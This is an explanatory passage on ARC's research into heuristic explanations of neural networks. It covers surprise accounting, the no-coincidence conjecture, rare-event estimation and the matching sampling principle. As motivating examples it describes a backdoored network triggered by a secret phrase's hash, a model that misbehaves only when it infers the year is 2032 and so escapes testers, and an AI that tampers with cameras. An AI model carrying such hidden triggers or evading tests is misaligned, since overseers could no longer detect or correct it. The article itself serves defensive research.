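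One of their own examples shows that an estimate can be excellent for typical behaviour but hopeless for rare events. Fifteen balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving in a random direction. If we presume that the balls move independently of one another, the estimated chance that most of them are on the left quickly approaches 50%, and the excess over 50% shrinks exponentially with time. The 50% is right for all practical purposes, but the estimate of the excess is wrong, because there is a tiny chance that all fifteen balls start out moving almost straight up and down, never collide, and stay on the left for a long time. That chance shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, where t is the time elapsed, so in the long run it accounts for nearly all of the excess. The presumption of independence misses it because it treats each pair of balls as having a fresh chance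 to collide at every moment.

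## How is the quality of a heuristic explanation counted in bits?

To discourage people from fitting a heuristic explanation to a known answer, ARC uses surprise accounting, which charges an explanation for every coincidence it relies on. The score is a sum, and lower is better:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The surprise of the explanation comes from the facts about the network that had to hold for the explanation to fit. A fact adds more surprise the less likely it was beforehand, and a fact that follows from earlier ones adds none. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the network's behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation.

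ARC compares the two terms to the length and tightness of a proof. Length and tightness have different units, so there is no obvious way to rank the long, tight cubic proof for the max-of-K transformers against the shorter, looser sub-cubic one. ARC's two terms are both measured in bits, so adding a detail to an explanation is worthwhile if it removes more bits from the second term than it adds to the first.

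### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Jacob Hilton's article for ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The circuit has eight inputs, which all go into both a top half and a bottom half. Each half combines them through four gates, then two, then one, and a final gate combines the results of the two halves. Some of the wires have a NOT gate, in no obvious pattern. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 settings of its inputs.

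Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so each TRUE carries 1 bit and the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits. A brute-force proof also has 256 cases.

The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. It could equally well have been an AND, so this fact takes 1 bit to specify. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25.

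The next pattern concerns the NOT gates. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the same place in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs: 8 where the inputs enter, 4 after the first gates, 2 after the next, and 1 leading into the final OR. In the first 8 pairs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT. In the other 7, either both have one or neither does. Each pair had an even chance of fitting this pattern, so the pattern adds 15 bits to the total.

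The pattern helps because the two wires in each of the first 8 pairs always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If one wire leads to an AND gate and the other to an OR gate, the outputs are opposite too. If the gates are the same type, the outputs agree as often as they disagree. No pattern in the gates has been noted yet, so the two cases count as equally likely and the correlation halves to −0.5. The remaining layers halve it to −0.25 and then −0.125. The chance that both inputs to the final OR are FALSE is therefore (1 − 0.125)/4, or about 0.219, instead of 0.25. The output is TRUE with probability 0.78125, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits. Describing the pattern adds 15 bits and using it removes 15.08, so the total barely falls, to 107.17.

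Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR in the same place, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so reversing a circuit's inputs and swapping its ANDs and ORs reverses its output. The bottom half's output is therefore always the opposite of the top half's, so one of them must be TRUE and no surprise remains.

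| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last of these explanations is a proof. Someone who knew only that the final gate was an OR could guarantee a TRUE output for just one of the 256 settings, because each half might output TRUE only when all eight inputs are TRUE. The same knowledge raises the heuristic estimate of how often the output is TRUE from 50% to 75%.

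The totals fall at every step partly because of the order in which the patterns are noticed. Someone who noticed the ANDs and ORs before the NOTs would add 7 bits to the explanation and save none, since random NOTs on the wires would still make the two halves look unrelated, and the total would rise to 114.25. This could be a problem for ARC's plan to automate the search, which is to start with a general explanation that has adjustable parameters and use gradient descent (the method that trains neural networks) to find the values with the least total surprise. A search that proceeds by small improvements may miss a pattern that lowers the total only in combination with another.

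The method also needs a known behaviour to explain, but nobody can check every input to a large network. Hilton suggests starting from what sampling shows, for example that a model does something bad less than once in a million runs, and then using the best explanation to estimate how rare it is. Someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time would probably still find the 23-bit explanation, and could then see that the output is always TRUE.

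### When is an explanation complete?

Even when the total is low, a lower one may be possible. To judge the total, ARC compares it with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour, which can also be measured in bits. Selecting something that occurs once in 2^k random tries takes k bits of optimization.

Hilton made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, using its negation as the bottom half, and joining the two with an OR. Using the negation fixed 7 gates and whether each of 14 wires had a NOT. The final gate also had to be an OR, and its two incoming wires had to match. That makes 23 yes-or-no choices, so a random circuit would have this form about once in 8.4 million tries. The explanation also comes to 23 bits, so Hilton concludes that there is no further structure to find.

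ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, uses this comparison to define full understanding. Someone fully understands a model when their estimate of its performance has no more bits of total surprise than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model.

An explanation can meet this standard without using the fewest possible bits. In the circuit, it is enough that no pair consists of two ANDs (or of two ORs, if an odd number of NOTs lie between the pair and the output), so the paired gates don't have to be of different types. For example, if A and B enter an OR in the top half and NOT A and NOT B enter an OR in the bottom half, at least one of the two outputs is always TRUE. A random pair meets the weaker condition with probability 3/4, so specifying it takes only 0.42 bits per pair instead of 1. The total falls to about 18.9 bits, and the explanation is still a proof.

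For a trained network, nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimization training applied. The upper limit is the number of bits that the weights take up, which is 32,000 for 1,000 weights of 32 bits each. ARC found a total of about 40 bits for a network with ten weights and could say only that this plausibly matches the optimization. The upper limit still rules out some explanations. For example, a network with ReLUs is linear within each of many regions of its input space, so one way to explain it is to check the regions one by one. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this soon takes far more bits than the weights contain.

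Under this standard, a lookup table can also be a perfectly good explanation, which many interpretability researchers might not expect. Suppose a network has memorized the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the answers follow no rule, a table of them takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. A random network would get every answer right once in 2^1000 tries, so the table's length equals the network's 1,000 bits of optimization, and no better explanation is available. But suppose a 50-bit rule gives the right answer to all but 20 of the questions. Listing the exceptions takes another 138 bits, because there are about 2^138 ways to choose 20 questions out of 1,000. The rule and its exceptions total 188 bits, so the 1,000-bit table is now a poor explanation.

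In the case without a rule, the total is 1,000 bits whether the explanation lists the answers or there is no explanation at all.

Accepting brute facts is riskier when the fact is something like "the model tells the truth". In a 2026 comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a researcher who had returned to ARC recalled that the group once expected to accept even the value of a chess queen as an unexplained regularity, and worried that the model's honesty might also be left unexplained. ARC now wants to explain everything that a network computes and to accept brute facts only about the data, preferably simple ones, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". The statement that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so assuming it would add many bits to the explanation.

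### Minimum description length

Surprise accounting resembles older ways of choosing between statistical models. The minimum description length principle favours the model that gives the shortest total when one adds the length of the model's description to the length of the data's description with the model's help. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which ARC calls very similar, also has two parts. For a model with k adjustable parameters that gives n observations a probability of L, half the BIC in bits is

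(k/2) · log₂ n + log₂(1/L)

The first part is a charge for parameters, and the second is the surprise of the data under the model.

When a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, Hilton replied that the two share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. In the circuit example, the data would presumably be the 256 settings, each with the output TRUE. The shortest description of these is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE or, if it must be built from gates, "A OR (NOT A)". That description doesn't explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. A heuristic explanation takes the original circuit as given rather than replacing it with a simpler one.

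One could instead treat the circuit itself as the data. Specifying it takes 45 bits, one for each of its 15 gates and one for each of the 30 wires that may have a NOT. Using the full pattern reduces this to 22 bits. Minimum description length would credit the pattern with shortening the description by 23 bits, but surprise accounting adds those bits to the total surprise, because a random circuit would be unlikely to have the pattern.

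### Surprising compared with what?

Every figure in the circuit example depends on what else the circuit could have been. Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit only because AND and OR were equally likely. Hilton calls such a set of alternatives a reference class. Here it consists of circuits with the same tree structure, in which each gate is randomly an AND or an OR and each wire randomly has a NOT or doesn't.

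If the gates could also have been XORs, which output TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE, the final OR would have a probability of 1/3 and take 1.58 bits. A pair of gates would consist of one AND and one OR with probability 2/9, so the seven pairs would take about 15.2 bits instead of 7. The same explanation of the same circuit would then take about 32 bits instead of 23. Another reader pointed out that one also has to say which gate is an OR. Identifying one of 15 gates would take up to 3.9 more bits, unless the final gate is special enough to need no extra bits.

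Comparing the explanation with the amount of optimization makes the problem less serious, because that amount also depends on the reference class. With XORs allowed, Hilton's way of making the circuit also amounts to about 32 bits of optimization, and the explanation still matches it. The comparison works only if both counts use the same class. For a trained network, it isn't clear that the seemingly natural choice, the random weights from which training starts, is the right standard for every fact an explanation might mention.

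Hilton conceded in 2024 that restricting the gates to ANDs and ORs was somewhat arbitrary, and that such choices make surprise accounting harder to formalize. ARC wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and even "subjective" ones that don't correspond to a precise probability distribution. Hilton said that a paper in preparation would explore these questions but that the core issue remained unresolved. In October 2024, Christiano and colleagues set the goal of finding a "distribution-free" way to judge estimates, but could not offer one.

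It is also somewhat unclear whether calculation adds bits to the total. In the circuit example, working out how the correlations shrink from layer to layer adds none, but Christiano and colleagues describe surprise accounting as a penalty for each computation in an argument. They suggest it as a partial remedy for misleading arguments that add up only the positive terms of a sum. Such arguments could still fool an estimator, but every term would add bits, so a search for low totals would tend to avoid them. If calculation never added bits, anyone could specify the whole circuit in 45 bits and run it on all 256 settings, which would beat the 107-bit explanation that uses both the final OR and the pattern of NOTs.

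Later proposals have a similar problem. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a former ARC intern, interprets a heuristic argument as a restricted distribution of circuits that makes the surprising behaviour likely. A comment under it suggests looking for the distributions that are simplest to describe. But simplicity depends on the description language, much as surprise depends on the reference class. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for very long descriptions but could easily exceed 23 bits.

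The ARC researcher who commented in 2026 describes a different plan, in which an estimator also receives a limited amount of computation. It should do well on a random network without any explanation. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, it would get one explanation of roughly a trillion parameters, good enough for typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need about n more bits of advice. This plan limits the size of an explanation without requiring anyone to assign a number of bits to each coincidence in it, but it still needs a definition of a random network. ARC still defines full understanding by surprise accounting, but in practice it now judges estimates mainly by their squared error for a given amount of computation.

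## Does every regular behaviour have a short explanation that can be found?

Compact proofs and heuristic explanations both assume that a network's regular behaviour has an explanation short enough to write down. ARC's plan also needs an algorithm that finds the explanation with a reasonable amount of computation. A short explanation could exist without such an algorithm, just as a padlock's combination is only a few digits long but a stranger may have to try every possible combination to find it.

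### Coincidences in mathematics

In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians believe some statements that nobody has proved. They are confident, for example, that 3 makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of π. Gowers's answer is the no-coincidence principle, which is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, there would have to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

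A regularity can have an explanation without having a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. When Neyman wrote, mathematicians had a heuristic explanation for this, but their only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the group tested the principle on famous theorems and conjectures. It nearly always found a heuristic argument that didn't feel much more complicated than the statement itself. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC found no simple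 argument for it. Matolcsi concludes that ARC is more or less committed to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

### A conjecture about random circuits

Neyman's formal version of the principle concerns reversible circuits, in which no gate gives the same output for two different inputs. A circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

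A random circuit is very unlikely to have property P. When n is 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs (2^40) end in 20 zeros. If the outputs behave like random strings, each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of ending in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should. The probability that none does is about e^(−2^20), which is less than one in 2^1,500,000. Neyman suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, with three bits entering each gate. For n = 20 there are fewer than 2^240,000 such circuits, so not even one should have property P by chance.

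Some circuits have it anyway. One that simply flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the reason is obvious from its structure. The conjecture is that such a reason always exists and that an algorithm can check it. More exactly, there is an algorithm V that receives a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- for every C with property P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept;
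- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The string π serves as a heuristic argument, and V is the program that reads it.

V must accept every circuit with property P when given the right string, but it may also accept some circuits that lack the property. Consider circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n without any visible pattern. By a similar estimate, about 37% of these have property P. V may be unable to tell which ones, so a string that identifies the unchanged bits should be enough for it to accept. Wrongly accepting some of these circuits does little harm, because a random circuit almost never leaves so many bits unchanged.

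This leniency makes the conjecture weaker than a demand for proofs. If V never accepted a circuit without property P, then π would amount to a proof, and every circuit with the property would have a short one. Neyman shows that this would imply NP = coNP, which roughly means that every logic circuit that never outputs TRUE has a short proof of that fact. Most complexity theorists, and ARC's researchers, think NP and coNP differ. If they are right, some circuits with property P have no short proof of it, so compact proofs can't cover every case, though heuristic explanations still might.

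ARC settled on reversible circuits after simpler versions had failed. The first version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. Many deep random circuits compute a constant, so this isn't much of a coincidence, and V could test for it without an explanation by trying a few random inputs. That test wouldn't work for property P, because a single input among 2^(2n) can violate it, and sampling would almost never find that input.

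### What would settle it?

ARC has proved the principle in one simpler setting, according to a researcher in the discussion under Neyman's post. The setting is a random graph with three groups of 10,000 points each, where every pair of points from different groups is linked with probability 1/100. Such a graph should contain about a million triangles, give or take 2,000. Far more than 10 million would be an outrageous coincidence. For large graphs of this type, there is always a short string that reveals enough of the structure to a verifier that only has time to read through the links. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC considers these settings too simple to be a serious test, so it moved on to circuits.

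The only experiments on reversible circuits are small. Neyman reports that when ARC picked small circuits at random from those with property P, the structure responsible was immediately evident. This is weak evidence about large circuits, where a reason could be much harder to see.

One commenter thought the general principle was almost certainly false. Some patterns in mathematics hold for an astronomically long time before they break, and some short statements have only astronomically long proofs. It would be strange if the two never coincided. Hilton replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that the principle doesn't apply to ordinary luck. It takes 10 bits to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to be explained by such a selection, as property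 P is by a wide margin. The commenter answered that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have blind spots, as proof systems do. Nobody in the discussion refuted this, though it isn't clear that the blind spots would include circuits with property P.

Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by sheer luck. Refuting it would also be hard, because a suitable V exists if NP = coNP, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) points this out and shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, in which V wrongly accepts as small a share of circuits as one likes. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. Hilton found the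 stronger versions plausible as well, since the verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the permitted share of errors shrinks. As of early December 2026, no person or AI system appears to have published a proof or a refutation.

A proof of the conjecture for circuits wouldn't fully settle the question for neural networks. If the string's length grew with the square of the network's size, a network with a trillion weights would need a string of 10^24 numbers. Neyman thinks a nearly linear length is enough, but the conjecture doesn't require the string to be that short. V might also accept strings that can't naturally be read as descriptions of structure. If the conjecture were false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group didn't fully understand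 a single non-trivial case of how to describe structure and use it in an estimate. Winer added that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Searching alongside training

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Paul Christiano argues that finding an explanation may take no more computation than training and running the network did. Given a formal definition of a good explanation, a computer can score any candidate, so finding a good one becomes a search problem much like training.

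If an explanation has no more parameters than the network, and developers had found the network by trying random weights, then finding the explanation by trying random explanations would take no longer. Real training works by small improvements, so the argument has to hold at each step. When a small change improves the network, an equally small or smaller change must be enough to update the explanation. Christiano thinks it very plausible that if this kind of local search works, gradient descent would too, although gradient descent is harder to analyse.

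The condition on each step matters because a search by small improvements could miss patterns that help only in combination, as in ARC's circuit of AND and OR gates. But that circuit is a poor test of Christiano's argument, because Hilton constructed it all at once, so there is no sequence of steps to follow.

Christiano also describes a case in which the explanation is larger than the model. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to state. Some patterns of cells, such as gliders, travel across the grid, and a correlation between distant cells might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. A search just long enough to find the rules wouldn't find that pattern. But the pattern can produce a large correlation only if it often emerges from random starting positions. A search of random grids that uses as much computation as the model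 uses to simulate them should therefore find it. This is why Christiano's bound includes the computation needed to run the model.

Christiano had no proof of the bound but knew of no clear counterexamples, and he thought this step was probably the main technical risk in ARC's plan. ARC has since stated the idea formally, allowing the explaining algorithm about as much time as training takes. But the search still needs a way to score explanations, and ARC has no general one.

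### Luck and cryptography

A result that occurs by chance has no structural reason. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, only 10 of which affect the output. The circuit outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 settings of those 10 bits. That is about 10 settings short of half, which is within the standard deviation of 16 expected if the outputs were random. An explanation should include only the fact that those ten bits matter. The estimator can then compute the 49% by checking the settings.

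Luck is harder to handle when someone has selected for it. Suppose that training consists of drawing a million random networks and keeping the one with the highest average output. Its average will typically be almost five standard deviations above the usual value, and nothing about how the network works explains that. An algorithm with access to the selection process can produce a short report of it. ARC admits that there is no succinct way to verify such a report, so anyone given only the weights and the report would have to trust it. ARC is content for the estimator to do the same. The estimate may then be accurate, but the explanation partly describes how the network was chosen, which is not what most interpretability researchers mean by an explanation.

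Cryptography mainly makes short explanations hard to find, even when they exist. A network that only computes a hash function is easy to deal with, since its outputs look random and a heuristic estimate can treat them as random. But suppose someone chooses a secret phrase and builds a network that misbehaves only when the hash of its input matches the hash of the phrase. The phrase is a short explanation of when the network misbehaves, and anyone who has it can confirm it with a single run. Finding it from the weights requires reversing the hash, which is infeasible if the hash function is secure.

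An entire network could be just as opaque. Winer writes that most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to rewrite any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone obfuscated a network's weights this way, the usual kinds of analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore how to achieve such obfuscation by making many small random changes to reversible circuits, the same kind of circuit that appears in Neyman's conjecture. If that works, someone could take a circuit with property P and scramble it until no efficient search would find why it has P. A short explanation could still exist, consisting of the original circuit, the reason it has P, and a record of the scrambling. Neyman's conjecture could therefore be true even if finding explanations in finished circuits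 were infeasible.

ARC's response is to track the training process and record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. In the example of the secret phrase, an algorithm that recorded the phrase as it was added wouldn't have to reverse the hash. This helps only if the algorithm was running at the time. Matolcsi asks what would happen if a company told ARC that it now only fine-tunes a base model from 2024. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

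Watching a network might not be enough either. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (ARC, 2022) discusses reasons to think that a network could contain two quite different mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC after becoming very sceptical of its plan, and gives the full version about a 0% chance of success, while colleagues usually said 10–20%. The scepticism is partly about the size of the task. Mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for a very long time, but nobody has created a formal language for them, and Matolcsi thinks doing so would be revolutionary. By 2025 ARC had made that project a lower priority to concentrate on neural networks.

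Matolcsi worried most about what ARC calls empirical regularities, the brute facts that a model learns from its data, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". An explanation has to accept these facts as given, and Matolcsi saw no clear way to distinguish them from the claim that the model behaves well.

A related problem is how to divide limited computation among all the things one could explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would normally count as better. But a search rewarded for finding such connections might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the parts of the model that matter. Restricting the search to "what the model understands" would avoid this, but Matolcsi doubts that the phrase has a clear enough meaning,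 especially for the tiny networks that ARC was studying.

The ARC researcher who answered in 2026 thinks the group no longer faces much of this difficulty. Because ARC now accepts brute facts only about the data, it doesn't need to decide which computations deserve an explanation. For instance, ARC should be able to work out from a chess model's weights how much losing the queen hurts its chances against a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. Details that follow no pattern add to the estimator's running time instead of to the explanation. The researcher acknowledges that this makes the plan look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC also can no longer dismiss a failure on a purely computational task by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity.

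Matolcsi also asks how an explanation could cover things outside the network. If a model solves problems with a Python interpreter or a search engine, its success depends partly on how the interpreter works or what is on the internet. ARC's answer in Matolcsi's time was that the explanation needs only the knowledge contained in the model. But ARC also wanted to explain the model's actual success rather than the model's beliefs about it, and Matolcsi never understood how the two aims were compatible. The 2026 answer is to learn facts about the environment from data, such as that the calculator gives correct results, and to take them as given when explaining the network's behaviour. This again raises the question of what to include, because someone must decide which facts to learn. ARC's researcher proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, and concedes that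 the group has given this area less attention.

Explanations that refer to goals raise a further difficulty. People can expect to find food in a shop without knowing where it comes from, because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. A concise explanation of a world full of agents has to include steps like this. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" fits both an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi saw no principle for deciding how much of an explanation may take this form.

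Finally, it isn't obvious what the explanation should cover during training. Developers train a language model to predict text before they train it for particular tasks, so ARC would have to explain why the model predicts text well, and the explanation would have to be general enough to adapt later to any specific behaviour. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, since the model's own abilities carry over in the same way, but finds the prospect daunting.

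Hilton agreed that the goal was daunting, but didn't think its value depended on ARC's original plan. Hilton thought the best case for the research was a formal framework for heuristic arguments, developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete reverse engineering of a network would be. Matolcsi answered that even this would require dealing with empirical regularities, unless ARC was content to explain networks one at a time on simple algorithmic tasks. After reflection and consulting others, Hilton conceded that no realistic application to AI alignment could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. Hilton still expected the problem to become much more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but agreed that the group should work on both in parallel to some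 extent.

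## Why did the test become doing as well as random sampling?

Hilton (2025) admitted in an October talk, *Low probability estimation*, that ARC had always found it confusing to say why an explanation had to meet ARC's standards for bits of surprise. ARC's newer test is based on what an explanation lets someone calculate. It compares the error of an estimate based on the explanation with the error of random sampling, using the same amount of computation for each. The test came out of work on the practical problem of estimating how often a network does something very rare.

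### Events too rare to sample

The obvious way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on n random inputs and count. If the event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it is about e^(−np). For a one-in-a-billion event and 65,536 runs, that chance is 99.993%. If the event never appears in those runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 1 in 22,000, so it could be one in a million or one in a trillion. If the one-in-a-billion event does appear once, the estimate is about 15,000 times too high.

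ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) explains why such small probabilities might matter. A network could behave well throughout testing and cause serious harm later, when its inputs change. Hilton's example is a model that misbehaves only when it infers that the year is 2032. Testers can feed it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model may detect inconsistent details, so the testers may never find an input that triggers the misbehavior.

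Estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an example. Suppose a program outputs TRUE only when the first 100 bits of a secure hash of its input are all zeros. Nobody could feasibly find such an input, but anyone who reads the program and presumes the bits are independent can immediately estimate the probability of TRUE as 2^−100.

### The 2024 experiments

Wu and Hilton (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024) tried to do this for transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, each of which drew the tokens in a sequence independently. The rare event was that a particular token, such as "tree", got the highest logit. They found the true probabilities by running the models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.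 The lowest of these figures are rough, since a one-in-a-billion token gets the highest logit only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. The methods being tested were limited to 2^16 (65,536) runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event happens exactly when a certain word appears, which is once in 10,000 inputs. If the sampler puts the word in half of its inputs, the event happens in half of the samples, and each occurrence is given a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000, which is the true probability. Wu and Hilton chose which tokens to make more common by using gradients, which indicate how much each input token pushes the model towards the target. One method adjusted the probability of each token separately, and the other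 took a random walk through possible inputs, swapping tokens as it went.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. The simpler one fits a bell curve. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the last layer's activations from each run into two parts: the component along a direction chosen for the target token, and the remainder. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and sorting avoids the need to go through them all.

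Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. Importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Both beat naive sampling, which is little better than guessing a constant at these probabilities. The result disappointed ARC, which had hoped that methods based on the model's internals would do best, but it was hardly a test of explanations. Activation extrapolation used only the last layer, and Hilton conceded that the methods ARC was hoping for would make much more use of earlier layers. The two families also aren't clearly distinct, because the importance samplers use gradients from inside the model too.

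The ranking has since become less clear. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reused the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because it never found an input that produced them. The Itakura–Saito loss of a zero estimate is infinite. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Quadratic logit decomposition never gave a zero estimate but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The activations it recombines are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

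Parulekar and Liu's method samples artificial activations and approaches the rare event in stages, much as a one-in-a-billion event can be broken into about thirty successive one-in-two events. Under a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, it did better than quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models and about as well on the third. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more than overestimates.

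Importance sampling also remains useful for more realistic models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues use it to estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer if asked the same question repeatedly. They draw answers from a version of the model they deliberately made unsafe, then reweight those answers.

### The matching sampling principle

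After the 2024 experiments, ARC went back to simpler networks and a more theoretical question. In 2025, Neyman set out ARC's answer as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Take a network M_θ with architecture M and weights θ, and let E(M_θ) and Var(M_θ) be the mean and variance of its output over random inputs. Someone who averages n random runs gets an expected squared error of Var(M_θ)/n. Let ε² stand for 1/n. Neyman's first version states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every ε > 0:

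- G(θ, π, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
- [G(θ, π, ε) − E(M_θ)]² ≤ ε² · Var(M_θ);
- G is mechanistic.

In words, every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as random sampling could in about the same time. If a network outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance of its output is 0.25. Sampling 10,000 inputs corresponds to ε = 0.01 and gives an expected squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point. The algorithm has to be at least as accurate in roughly the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times.

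Using random sampling as the standard makes explanations easier to compare, because the amount of computation is fixed and only the error varies, whereas two compact proofs can differ in both length and tightness. It also avoids the unsolved problem with counting bits, which was how to decide what else the network could have been.

ARC believes the principle because it sees a network's behaviour as a combination of structure and randomness. The explanation supplies the structure, and the estimator can deal with the randomness by checking cases, which is all a sampler does. In ARC's circuit, only ten of the 100 input bits matter, so there are 1,024 effectively random outputs. If there is time for 512 runs, a sampler that has no information about which bits matter will repeat some cases and miss others, with a typical error of about 2.2 percentage points. An estimator with that information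 can check 512 different cases and count the rest as half TRUE, with a typical error of about 1.1 points. This modest improvement is why Neyman only conjectures that estimators can match sampling in general.

With more structure, the advantage can be enormous. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10^−18, and a sampler would need about 10^18 runs to see it once. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results. About 300 million runs in total would be enough to see each condition about 100 times.

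The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the catastrophe would have a probability of one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling meets the first two requirements, at least on average, and needs no explanation of the network, so the principle would be trivial without the third. A mechanistic estimator, which Christiano and colleagues called deductive, has to derive its answer from the structure of the network.

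Neyman illustrates the difference with a network that takes n bits as input. A simple heuristic argument suggests only that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would give an average of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2^n, which is about 0.0001 if n is 20. Nothing in the explanation connects those 100 outputs to the rest, so the estimate for the rest stays at 0.

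Ignoring a hundred 1s in a row makes the estimator a worse predictor, since they are strong evidence that something makes the network output 1. But sampling doesn't identify the reason, which is what ARC wants. If the network does always output 1, Neyman expects a short explanation of that to exist, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has the explanation.

The three-condition example doesn't fully meet this requirement. Multiplying the probabilities is deductive, but estimating each one from a million runs is ordinary sampling. A fully mechanistic estimate would also have to derive those probabilities from the network.

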